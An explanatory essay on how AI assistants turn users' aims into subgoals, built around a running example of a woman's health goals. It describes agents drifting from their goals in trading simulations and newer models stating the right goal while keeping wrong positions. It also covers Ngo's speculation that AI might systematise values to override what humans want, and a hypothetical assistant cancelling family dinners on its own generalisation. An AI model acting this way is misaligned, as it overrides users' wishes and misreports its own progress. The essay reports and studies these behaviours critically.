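This is weak evidence of surrogation, because the people with a bonus earned more by saving more. They may have remembered the water quality but preferred the money. *Surrogation*, a study of measurement and mental effort, found that a measure can lead managers to surrogate even when their pay doesn't depend on it. That result matters more for Mara, because she won't be paid by the kilo, but her assistant may well show her a graph.

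People may replace a strategy with a measure because measures are easier to think about. In *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more to phrases about measures than to phrases about strategy. This evidence is indirect, because the scans don't show anyone replacing a strategy with a measure.

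The best-known case outside the laboratory is the American bank Wells Fargo, whose employees opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent. In a 2019 article reprinted in the NZ Herald, Michael Harris and Bill Tayler, one of the researchers behind the pay experiments, argue that the bank's strategy was to build long-term relationships with customers. It tracked this by counting each customer's products, and staff worked to raise that number. Harris and Tayler acknowledge other explanations, including sales quotas, bonuses and a permissive culture, and we can't separate the effects of these from those of surrogation by looking at a single scandal.

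Experiments have found some ways to reduce surrogation. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that managers surrogated less when they had chosen the strategy themselves. To the researchers' surprise, deliberating about the strategy without choosing it did not reduce it. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) found that a measurement system with some built-in flexibility reduced surrogation when the business environment was changing quickly and each investment meant giving up another one.

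UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* explains the 2023 study with an example similar to Mara's, in which someone on a "health journey" counts steps and neglects nutrition, posture and mental health. Mara's assistant could display her breathing, sleep and missed dinners next to her step count. It could also let her choose what to track, though choosing a firm's strategy in an experiment is quite different from choosing what to do about one's own health.

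An article in MIT Sloan Management Review objects to this kind of criticism, saying that blaming metrics for bad management is like blaming speedometers for drunk driving. The comparison is partly fair, because without some measure Mara couldn't tell after six weeks whether the walks were working. But a speedometer doesn't make drivers forget their destination, whereas the experiments suggest that a measure can change what people pay attention to.

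### Subgoals that outlive their reason

Suppose Mara has told the assistant about her knee, and a physiotherapist advises her to avoid stairs for six weeks. The assistant asks for ground-floor meeting rooms and plans routes with lifts. This serves her aim, because her knee has to heal before she can climb the stairs with her daughter. If the assistant is still doing this four months later, it is keeping her from climbing stairs, which is what she wanted to get better at.

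AI researchers study this as part of goal drift, an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. In a team of agents, one may put its own role ahead of the team's task. For instance, an agent assigned to compare gyms for Mara might keep comparing them long after she has enough information to choose.

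Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents could drop a temporary goal once it had served its purpose. Each agent managed a fictional fund's investments. Its overall goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but it was instructed to pursue profit first, as a step towards that goal. It could stop pursuing profit when, for example, the fund's assets passed $5 billion. The agent had to look up the fund's assets, notice that they had passed the threshold, and switch to minimising emissions. The researchers varied the length of the profit phase, up to 64 simulated quarters, then observed the agent for ten more.

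The experiment measured drift through both action and inaction. An agent drifted through action when it failed to put available money into low-emission companies. If it invested 80 per cent of its money in those companies without an earlier profit phase, and 60 per cent after one, its score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. An agent drifted through inaction when it kept high-emission shares it had bought earlier, although its instructions told it to sell them.

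All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs and drifted only slightly through inaction in the hardest conditions. Across the models, drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through action. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only the right shares but increasingly held on to the wrong ones. Mara's assistant might likewise stop requesting ground-floor rooms but leave the six months of them already in her calendar.

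Arike and colleagues also tested whether the drift occurred because the original instructions were too far back in the text. When they replaced the profit phase with equally long filler, most of the drift disappeared, so distance alone did not explain most of it. They then replaced the agent's earlier responses with nonsense sentences, and drift scores rose with the number of sentences. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of what they have been doing. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, and it is indirect, because an agent that copies nonsense can't buy or sell anything and so gets the worst possible score without pursuing profit.

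They advised against using their test to compare later models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet already had a close to perfect score. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) therefore made the test harder. They first gave newer models the single goal of making a profit, then pressured them with news stories and emails that argued for protecting the environment. The newer models kept to their goal for 30 quarters. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted from the goal, several of them continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

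In another test, closer to Mara's stairs, cutting emissions was the temporary goal and profit the lasting one. GPT-4o mini worked through the 32 quarters of the temporary goal and ten more after it should have switched to profit, and then another model took over. Most of the models that took over recognised that the goal was now profit and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old environmental shares. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected everything within ten quarters.

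Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in an agent's original instructions halfway through a run, without announcing it. GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched. So if Mara corrected a goal in her assistant's settings, the assistant might still pursue the old one because its records contain months of earlier behaviour.

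These results come from a trading game with two directly opposed goals, and stronger models have since replaced the ones tested. In a second, emergency-room simulation, the effect of taking over from a weaker agent depended heavily on the setting. The exact scores are therefore a poor guide to how often an assistant in 2026 would keep Mara off the stairs. The more useful finding is that an agent can know the right goal and still leave old decisions in place.

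Asking a model to state its goal can therefore miss drift. In the 2025 experiments, models that drifted more were also more likely to state the wrong goal, so asking would have exposed many of them. But the newer models could often name the right goal while holding the wrong shares. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) criticises evaluations that accept an agent's own report that it has finished. Mara would learn more from checking next month's bookings than from asking the assistant whether it remembers her aim.

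The same paper distinguishes two kinds of drift that need different repairs. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from what the agent is reading, so putting it back helps. In binding drift, the goal and the thing it concerns are both there, but the agent loses the connection between them. The assistant might still have "avoid strain for six weeks" and "knee" in its notes, yet apply the limit to her swimming and not to the stairs. Repeating the instruction wouldn't help much. Storing one entry that links the restriction, the stairs, the knee and the end date would be better.

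### A reading of the aim that she doesn't hold

An assistant can choose an excellent measure, keep it up to date and still pursue the wrong goal. Suppose Mara wants to "be healthier", and the assistant takes this to mean living longer. It sets targets for her cholesterol and blood pressure, and she meets them all. Her risk of heart disease falls, but she wanted to climb the stairs without stopping halfway, and she still can't.

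We can tell this mistake apart from going too low by imagining that the measure is perfect. If body weight tracked Mara's fitness exactly, plan A would no longer beat plan B, and the problem would be gone. But with a perfect measure of her heart disease risk, she would still be breathless, because she wasn't asking about that risk. The assistant has to return to "be healthier" and make it concrete in a different way.

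Misreading a goal can also look like goal drift. In the trading simulation, some agents said they were maximising profit but kept part of the portfolio in other shares. Menon and colleagues suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, so they explicitly required the budget to include shares the fund already held. GPT-5-mini, which had struggled before, then followed the goal perfectly and consistently. Most other models improved slightly or not at all. GPT-5-mini had apparently understood its goal too narrowly rather than abandoned it.

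The researchers give two possible explanations for such misreadings. The agent may be unsure what the instruction means, or it may favor a reading that suits preferences it already had. Mara's assistant might choose weight loss for the second reason if its training data contained far more about dieting than about stairs. Explicit instructions would help in either case. But the researchers knew exactly what they wanted from the fund, whereas Mara may not realize that longevity wasn't the point until she sees a plan full of blood tests. Tempo tends to read too much into people's self-descriptions, which shows that a system can choose the wrong branch even when given a full account of what she wants.

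### When the assistant aims too high

When the gym closed, reasoning upward helped the assistant look for other ways for Mara to get fit and see a friend. But if the assistant continues upward, it may reach a purpose so general that Mara's own wishes seem like poor ways to achieve it.

In his essay *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how an agent with several values can come to see them as special cases of one simpler, broader value. The agent weighs simplicity against what Ngo calls conservatism, which means preserving its existing values and goals. His clearest human example is utilitarianism, which replaces many separate moral intuitions with the aim of maximising welfare. Someone who values honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, conclude that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever that is useful.

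Ngo thinks the same could happen to advanced AI systems. A system that had learned to value obedience and human morality might combine them into "doing what the human would have wanted, in some idealized setting", which would allow it to ignore what the human does want. Ngo accepts that the account is very speculative, and thinks AI systems may systematise their values much less than people do.

Applied to Mara's family dinners, the reasoning could run like this:

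1. Mara values her health, her family and her friendships.
2. All of these are forms of wellbeing.
3. A family dinner contributes nutrients and company to her wellbeing.
4. A nutrient drink and a weekly video call would supply as much of both, and would free an hour every evening for exercise.
5. The assistant should therefore replace the dinners.

The mistake is in the third step, which treats the dinner as a means to other goods. If eating together is part of what family life is for Mara, nothing in the drink can replace it, just as a stairlift couldn't replace climbing the stairs herself. Objecting that a video call is worse company than a dinner doesn't address this mistake, because it still judges the dinner by the company it provides, and a better video call would answer the objection. "Wellbeing" may be a good name for what she cares about, but the assistant can't infer from the name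 what she can do without.

A commenter on the essay doubts that an agent would ever reason this way. The commenter argues that an agent that cares about several particular things has no reason to start caring about a general value instead. It might use the general value as a shortcut, but it would keep checking that the shortcut still served those particular things. Someone who loves Alice and Bob could work to improve the whole economy and still be doing it for them.

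Ngo replies that particular values often don't settle what to do when they conflict, and sometimes aren't well defined. Appealing to a more general value can provide answers, but it can also change the particular values, much as Darwin's theory changed what people meant when they said an animal suited its environment. For example, it isn't obvious whether a takeaway in front of the television counts as one of Mara's family dinners, or whether a meal when her daughter is out does. If the assistant decides by asking what the dinners are for, it has already begun to redefine them.

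Another way to settle such cases is to add exceptions to the rule. A second line of discussion under the essay compares moral judgment to skill at chess, where experts' rules become more detailed and gain exceptions. Mara could say that a takeaway counts, that dinner can move when her daughter has a match, and that Wednesdays are flexible. She doesn't need a theory of wellbeing to do this, but her exceptions won't cover everything, so the assistant will sometimes have to generalise or ask.

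Some recasting is also ordinary moral growth rather than a failure. Ngo's examples include people who extend their concern for themselves and those around them to a much wider circle, and people whose separate worries about damage to nature become a commitment to environmentalism. Mara might similarly realize that she values the dinners as a way of being there for her family, and decide that breakfast together would do on the days she works late.

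Mara ends up wanting fewer dinners, which is much the same conclusion the assistant reached. The difference is partly that she made the change herself. She tested the general idea against the meals she remembers and could have rejected it, whereas the assistant acted on its own generalisation. Her approval afterwards isn't enough on its own to show growth, because someone who has adopted a new general value will naturally approve of what follows from it. The utilitarian in Ngo's example presumably approves of his lies. Better evidence would be that Mara, before she has got used to the change, can see what she would lose and still prefers the change. An assistant may suggest that breakfast could serve the same purpose, but it shouldn't cancel dinners to persuade her.

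Ngo also describes the opposite process, value concretization, in which values become narrower. An AI system might learn to value resources in general, then train for a long time in settings where money is the only resource, and end up valuing only money. This resembles making a goal concrete at too low a level. But people who start out valuing friendship in general often come to care mainly about particular friends, and Mara would be right to resist if her assistant tried to replace a friend of hers with someone more punctual.

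### Whether one level is right

No fixed level avoids all four failures. An assistant that has gone too low needs to ask what the measure was for, while one that has gone too high needs to return to what Mara asked. An assistant on the wrong branch may already be at the right level, and a frozen subgoal was right when the assistant adopted it. The best level for one decision can also be wrong for the next. For example, "keep up with my daughter" helps in choosing between walking and dieting, but not in choosing what time to leave the office.

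The assistant could instead keep several levels in view and check each step against the one above. It would ask whether the lunchtime walks are still improving Mara's fitness, whether the fitness is making the stairs easier, and whether the stairs still matter to her for her daughter's sake. This fits the goal layer that Molinaro and colleagues propose. They suggest treating the steps not as commitments but as hypotheses about how to reach an outcome, which people can test and drop.

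Checking only the next level up would miss some mistakes. Suppose four links connect a walk to Mara's highest relevant aim, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of holding. The chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. The assistant should therefore sometimes skip the middle levels and ask Mara whether playing with her daughter has become easier.

Checking upward, against the more general goal, also can't catch an assistant that aims too high. If that goal is "wellbeing" and the assistant has already decided what wellbeing contains, the nutrient drink passes. The drink fails only if the assistant also checks downward, asking whether the general goal still includes the particular things Mara cares about. If a theory of her wellbeing leaves out Tuesday's dinner, that is a reason to doubt the theory.

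This checking takes effort. Suppose the reason for a subgoal has a 5 per cent chance of ceasing to apply each week, an outdated subgoal does 4 points of harm a week, and each check takes 1 point of Mara's attention.

| Time between checks | Weekly cost of checking | Weekly harm from outdated subgoals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 weeks | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| 12 weeks | 0.08 | 0.94 | 1.02 |

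With these invented numbers, asking every week is about as bad as asking four times a year, and asking every three weeks is roughly half as bad as either. A subgoal that could do more harm should be checked more often. Some subgoals need hardly any checks, because the assistant can record at the start when they should end.

Molinaro and colleagues suggest other ways to limit the burden. The assistant would retrieve only the goals relevant to the current request. It would show the user its interpretation when that interpretation materially changes a plan, and ask mainly when different interpretations would lead to very different commitments. For example, it should tell the user if it is about to move dinner, but it needn't explain how a reminder to bring a towel contributes to family life.

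Each extra level also requires another inference about Mara that could be wrong, and a mistake near the top could affect dozens of steps below it. When the assistant isn't confident about a higher goal, it may do better to carry out a clear, harmless request as she made it. For example, if she asks for a swimming lesson on Saturday, it can book one without first working out what she means by health.

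## Who writes the subgoals

Suppose the assistant avoids all these mistakes and gives Mara a subgoal: "I will walk briskly for 25 minutes at lunch on four workdays a week for twelve weeks, so that I can talk while climbing the stairs." The walks would probably help and wouldn't interfere with dinner, and Mara agrees that this is what she meant. Two weeks later she has gone for one walk, perhaps because she never came to think of the goal as her own.

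### Well-formed goals and goals of one's own

Mara's subgoal does well on the SMART checklist, which George Doran published for managers in 1981. In the version most people now use, a goal should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. Her subgoal names an activity, she can count the walks, she has the lunch breaks, the walks serve her aim, and the plan ends after twelve weeks. "Walk more" would fail on at least two points. But the checklist mostly covers a goal's form. "Relevant" is the closest it comes to covering whether the goal suits Mara, and someone who reads only the goal can't judge that.

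Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine". Pierce, Kostova and Dirks point out in *The State of Psychological Ownership* that people feel it for immaterial things as well as objects. The feeling grows when people control a thing, put something of themselves into it and come to know it well.

Self-concordance concerns how a goal fits the person. Sheldon and Elliot (1999), in *Goal striving, need satisfaction, and longitudinal well-being*, define it as a goal's consistency with someone's "developing interests and core values". To measure it, researchers ask people to rate four reasons for pursuing the goal, often from 1 to 5, and calculate

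self-concordance = (intrinsic + identified) − (introjected + external).

Intrinsic reasons for pursuing a goal are about enjoyment, and identified reasons are about believing that the goal matters. Introjected reasons are about avoiding guilt or shame, and external reasons are about pressure from other people or the situation.

Mara could have ownership without self-concordance, or the reverse, as these invented ratings show.

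| Goal | Intrinsic | Identified | Introjected | External | Self-concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lose eight kilos", which Mara wrote after remarks from her sister | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | −6 |
| "Walk up the hill with my daughter on Sundays", which the assistant wrote | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

Mara chose the weight goal, wrote it down and stuck it on the fridge, so it feels like hers, though she pursues it mostly out of guilt. The hill walk suits her much better, but she had no part in choosing it, and it feels like someone else's goal.

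In Sheldon and Elliot's model, people put more sustained effort into self-concordant goals, so they are more likely to achieve them, and they gain more well-being from achieving them. The model fit three longitudinal data sets. Smith, Ntoumanis and Duda (2007) found a similar link between motives and effort in athletes, and differences in goal specificity or difficulty did not explain it.

### An experiment with goals written by AI

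Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized but Unowned*, tested what happens when a language model writes people's goals for them. They registered their main predictions in advance and recruited 470 American adults. Everyone first wrote at least 100 words about the past year, including what had felt rewarding and frustrating. A randomly chosen group then read a short explanation of SMART goals and wrote three of their own, each 30 to 50 words long. The others received three goals of the same length that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections, and had to retype them word for word so that both groups did a similar amount of typing.

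A second language model graded every goal from 1 to 5 on the SMART criteria. The participants' own goals averaged 3.70 and GPT-5.2's averaged 4.69, a difference of more than two standard deviations. Human raters who graded 90 of the goals found a gap of similar size. But participants mostly felt more positive about the goals they had written themselves.

| Average rating (1–7) | Goals people wrote | Goals GPT-5.2 wrote |
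|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Importance | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Confidence in achieving the goal | 5.70 | 4.98 |
| Difficulty | 4.66 | 4.09 |
| Clarity | 6.07 | 6.18 |

The difference in clarity was not statistically significant. Chi and colleagues had expected GPT-5.2's better-structured goals to make people at least as confident, but found that they made people less confident.

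Two weeks later, 332 participants came back, in similar proportions from both groups. Of those who had written their own goals, 72.8 per cent said they had acted on at least two of the three, compared with 46.6 per cent of those whose goals GPT-5.2 had written. Those who wrote their own also remembered their goals more accurately, even though GPT-5.2's goals contained more numbers and deadlines.

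Chi and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect of authorship passes through ownership. This method multiplies the effect of authorship on ownership by the link between ownership and the outcome among people in the same group. The gap in commitment between the groups was 1.52 points, and the estimated effect through ownership was about 1.29 points for someone with average confidence in their own abilities. Across all the ratings, ownership accounted for 84 to 108 per cent of the effect. (A figure above 100 means that the remaining difference slightly favours GPT-5.2's goals.) SMART scores explained none of the gap in commitment, importance or confidence. Ownership accounted for only 32 per cent of the effect on whether people acted, and the uncertainty range for that estimate nearly reaches zero.

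The researchers randomly assigned people to write their own goals or receive goals written by GPT-5.2, but they couldn't control whether people felt the goals were their own. Someone who receives a goal they don't care about will probably rate it low on ownership, commitment and importance. The researchers measured importance by asking whether the goal "reflects what I truly want", so the lower ratings for GPT-5.2's goals suggest that it often chose the wrong ones. The model had only a short reflection to work from, while people writing their own goals could pick something they already planned to do or had already started. The experiment therefore changed both who chose the goals and who worded them. A third group, whose members chose a goal and left the wording to the model, would have helped separate the two effects.

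*A Cautionary Tale About AI-Generated Goal Suggestions* (Lieder, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested an algorithm that chooses which goal a person should put first. People listed at least five of their own goals and estimated the value of each and the hours it would take, and the algorithm recommended one. Median motivation was 6.3 out of 10 for the recommended goal, compared with 8 among people who chose their most important goal for the week. Median self-concordance was 2 compared with 4. The wording can't explain these gaps, because people had written all the goals themselves. The algorithm did favour small tasks that were quick to finish, but a goal picked at random from the list was no more motivating (6 out of 10). The most likely explanation is that people know which of their goals they care about most, and neither the algorithm nor random selection could identify that goal as well.

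In Chi and colleagues' experiment, the loss of ownership was greatest among people with low self-efficacy, who have little general confidence in their ability to get things done. That loss lowered their commitment by an estimated 1.57 points, compared with 1.01 for people with high self-efficacy. The loss of ownership was large in both groups, and self-efficacy explained only an extra 1.5 per cent of the variation in ownership. Chi and colleagues argue that less confident people are the most likely to ask an AI for help, although participants in the experiment couldn't choose whether to do so. If Mara told the assistant that she never sticks to anything, it might respond by doing more of the work for her. Chi and colleagues recommend instead giving such people more questions, examples and choices, and leaving the writing to them.

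The evidence on action is also fairly weak. Participants reported their own actions, and those who wrote their own goal may be more reluctant to admit that they ignored it. One concrete step in two weeks counted as acting, so a single lunchtime walk would count as much as eight. Participants also had no chance to reject or reword GPT-5.2's goals, whereas most real assistants would let Mara say "not mornings" or "that's not really it".

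### Chatbots that help people form their own goals

In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026) compared five chatbots that let users choose their own goals. Each of 543 people in Britain set one goal and made an if-then plan, which is a plan that ties an action to a cue (for example, "when I close my laptop at noon, I put on my walking shoes"). The simplest chatbot explained what makes a good goal and plan, then let people type theirs in. A scripted one led them through the process step by step. The other three used GPT-4o to add personalised examples, questions about anything missing, or both.

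| Chatbot | Specificity of goal (0–4) | Quality of plan (0–4) | Commitment (1–5) | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple form | 2.15 | 0.85 | 4.22 | 5.87 |
| Script | 2.74 | 2.11 | 4.06 | 5.56 |
| Script and examples | 2.63 | 1.79 | 3.93 | 5.52 |
| Script and questions | 3.41 | 3.29 | 3.96 | 5.36 |
| Script, examples and questions | 3.62 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 5.22 |

Questions such as "When exactly do you want to achieve it?" greatly improved people's goals and plans, while adding only examples to the script did not. But people who used the chatbot with every feature had weaker intentions to act than people who used the simple form. Their commitment was also lower, but that difference wasn't statistically reliable. They had all chosen their own goals, so a loss of authorship can't easily explain this. Working out the details may have shown them how much effort the goal would take, or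 the questioning may have felt pushy. The study didn't follow them afterward, so we don't know whether they did less.

Another trial did follow people up. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) asked 517 employed adults to set three career goals for the coming month. One group had no help. Another spent at least 20 minutes answering written questions about their background, priorities and what energised them. The third spent an average of about 22 minutes discussing much the same topics with "Leon", an AI coach that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

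After two weeks, the 323 people in the final analysis rated their progress on a seven-point scale. The averages were 3.02 with no help, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.45 with Leon. Leon did better than no help, but the difference between Leon and the questionnaire could easily be due to chance. Of the 84 people who quit during the first session, 53 were in the questionnaire group. The people who stayed in that group may have been unusually persistent, which would make the questionnaire look better than it was.

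Leon's users felt more accountable for their goals than the questionnaire group, and in the researchers' mediation analysis this feeling accounted for 0.15 points of progress. Self-concordance was about the same in all three groups and did not predict progress. So Leon may have helped the way Mara's friend does by expecting her at the gym on Thursday, without bringing users' goals closer to their values. The result is also slight evidence against Sheldon and Elliot's model, though two weeks is a short time to test sustained effort.

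In *GROW*, Shah, Lalwani and Salam (2026) built a coach for university students that starts further up the goal hierarchy. It asks students what matters to them in four areas of life, such as relationships and studies, and has them rate from 1 to 7 how closely their recent actions match. The student then chooses a goal and makes it SMART by answering the coach's questions. In one example, a student who wants less stress decides to play the guitar for ten minutes a day and to keep it near the bed as a reminder.

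Five practitioners, including three clinical psychologists, tried GROW first and rated its goal setting 4.6 out of 5 for usefulness. Thirty students then used it for a week, and 87 per cent found it at least somewhat helpful for their goals. One student complained that the coach "always agrees with me" and wished it asked more questions. After four days, when use became optional, eleven students continued daily and eight stopped altogether. The students' well-being scores fell by about 0.15 points in the first half of the week and rose by about 0.45 in the second. With no comparison group, the study can't show whether GROW caused these changes or whether starting from values makes any difference.

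### Letting the person decide

Many designers of these systems want the AI to propose and the person to decide. Applied to Mara's walks, their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Mara has to take the walks herself.
2. She is more likely to take them if she thinks of the goal as her own.
3. She is more likely to think of it that way if she had a real part in choosing and forming it.
4. The assistant can improve the goal without taking that part away from her.
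5. Only Mara can say whether the goal is what she meant.

Chi and colleagues provide some support for the link between ownership and action, since people who felt more ownership at the start were more likely to act later. Acting later can't have created the earlier feeling, but a goal that suited someone better could have increased both. The claim about taking part in writing the goals has stronger support, because who wrote them was assigned at random. The evidence that an assistant can help without taking over is mixed. Chatbot questions made goals more specific but may have reduced people's intention to act, while Leon's users made more progress than people with no help. Mara's authority over what she meant doesn't depend on these results, because the assistant could be wrong about what she wanted even if she followed its goals as faithfully as her own.

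However, it may be better if the AI doesn't propose the subgoals. People had no way to reject the goals GPT-5.2 wrote, and tailored examples helped little in the chatbot comparison. Chi and colleagues recommend that the user write the first draft and the AI suggest revisions. Mara would type something rough like "get out at lunch more" and then answer questions about which days and for how long. None of these experiments tested letting people choose from several proposals and edit the one they like.

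A user's decision may also give little protection. People can adopt a suggested meaning without noticing, as the coffee drinkers did, and dissatisfaction won't reliably warn them. Lieder and colleagues found that users were about as satisfied with random recommendations as with the algorithm's (0.57 and 0.61 on a scale from −3 to 3). Mara might therefore approve a goal that an assistant had picked at random. Being able to reword the goal, as Tempo's users can, helps only if she notices something wrong. It's therefore worth asking for her own draft first, so that she has something to compare with the assistant's version.

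Some people would rather have the work done for them. Mara might say that she makes decisions all day and wants somebody to tell her what to do at lunch, which is partly why people hire personal trainers. Choosing to hand over a decision is still a choice, and a rule that she must write her own goals would override it. Such a rule could also backfire. If the rates in Chi and colleagues' experiment held more widely, 72.8 per cent of people who wrote their own goals would act on at least two, compared with 46.6 per cent of people who received them. But suppose some people give up when asked to write, and then do nothing. Finished goals would get more people moving whenever fewer than

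46.6 / 72.8 ≈ 64 per cent

were willing to write their own. The many people who abandoned Schimpf and colleagues' questionnaire suggest that this isn't far-fetched, though a 20-minute minimum is more than Mara's assistant would need to ask for.

Ownership should also matter less when an AI carries out the steps. Chi and colleagues contrast a goal with an email, which is finished once someone sends it, whereas someone who sets a goal still has to carry it out. If the assistant books the pool and moves the meetings, Mara needs motivation only for the swimming. But a lack of motivation also protects her from plans she doesn't believe in. When she has to do everything herself, she usually gives them up within a fortnight, as she nearly did with the lunchtime walks. An agent would carry on booking, paying and rescheduling. So as the assistant does more by itself, it depends less on Mara feeling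 that the plan is hers, but it becomes more important to check that she endorses it.

### When the aim is still taking shape

Mara can't simply compare a goal with her aim if the aim isn't settled, and the assistant's questions will help settle it. If the assistant asks how she'll measure her progress, she may choose the stairs because they are easy to check, and later believe she had them in mind all along. The question would then have made her aim clearer, but it may also have changed it.

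It is hard to tell whether Leon's conversations helped people discover what they wanted or steered them. Although the task was to set career goals, 40.3 per cent of the goals people set with Leon were about something else, compared with 13.2 per cent for people with no help and 10.6 per cent for the questionnaire group. Schimpf and colleagues suggest that the conversations may have uncovered priorities that meant more to people. They had told Leon not to force goals on anyone and to follow users who cared more about something outside work. Users who set at least one non-career goal also had higher self-concordance than Leon's other users. But people may well enjoy their hobbies more than their career plans however they chose them, and the trial can't rule out that Leon's questions drew them away from work.

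Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to coaches that begin with different topics, such as energy or family. If people mostly end up with goals about the topic they discussed first, the coach's opening is shaping their goals. Mara might then end up with different goals if an assistant opened by asking about her sleep rather than her daughter.

That wouldn't make either aim a mistake. Friends and doctors influence what people want too, and without any questions Mara might stay at "be healthier" for years. But if she had no aim that definite before the conversation, her endorsement can't mean that the goal matches one she already had. Her approval at the end isn't enough to count as endorsement either, since she might have approved after either opening.

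A better standard would look at how Mara came to hold the goal. She should have seen at least one serious alternative, known which ideas came from the assistant, and found it easy to say no. She should also still want the goal some weeks later, when the assistant asks an open question without reminding her of her earlier answer. A goal the assistant suggested could pass all these checks, and one Mara wrote herself, such as losing eight kilos to quiet her sister, could fail some of them.

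This kind of endorsement has to let people change their minds, including by giving up a goal. Suppose Mara says that she wants to run ten kilometres. The assistant asks which evenings she would train, and she loses interest when she pictures three missed dinners and a sore knee. Schimpf and colleagues suggest that lower commitment can protect people from goals that turn out not to suit their real aims, though this conversation would score as a failure on the usual measures of commitment and intention to act. A company that trained its assistant to maximise commitment would teach it to avoid such questions.
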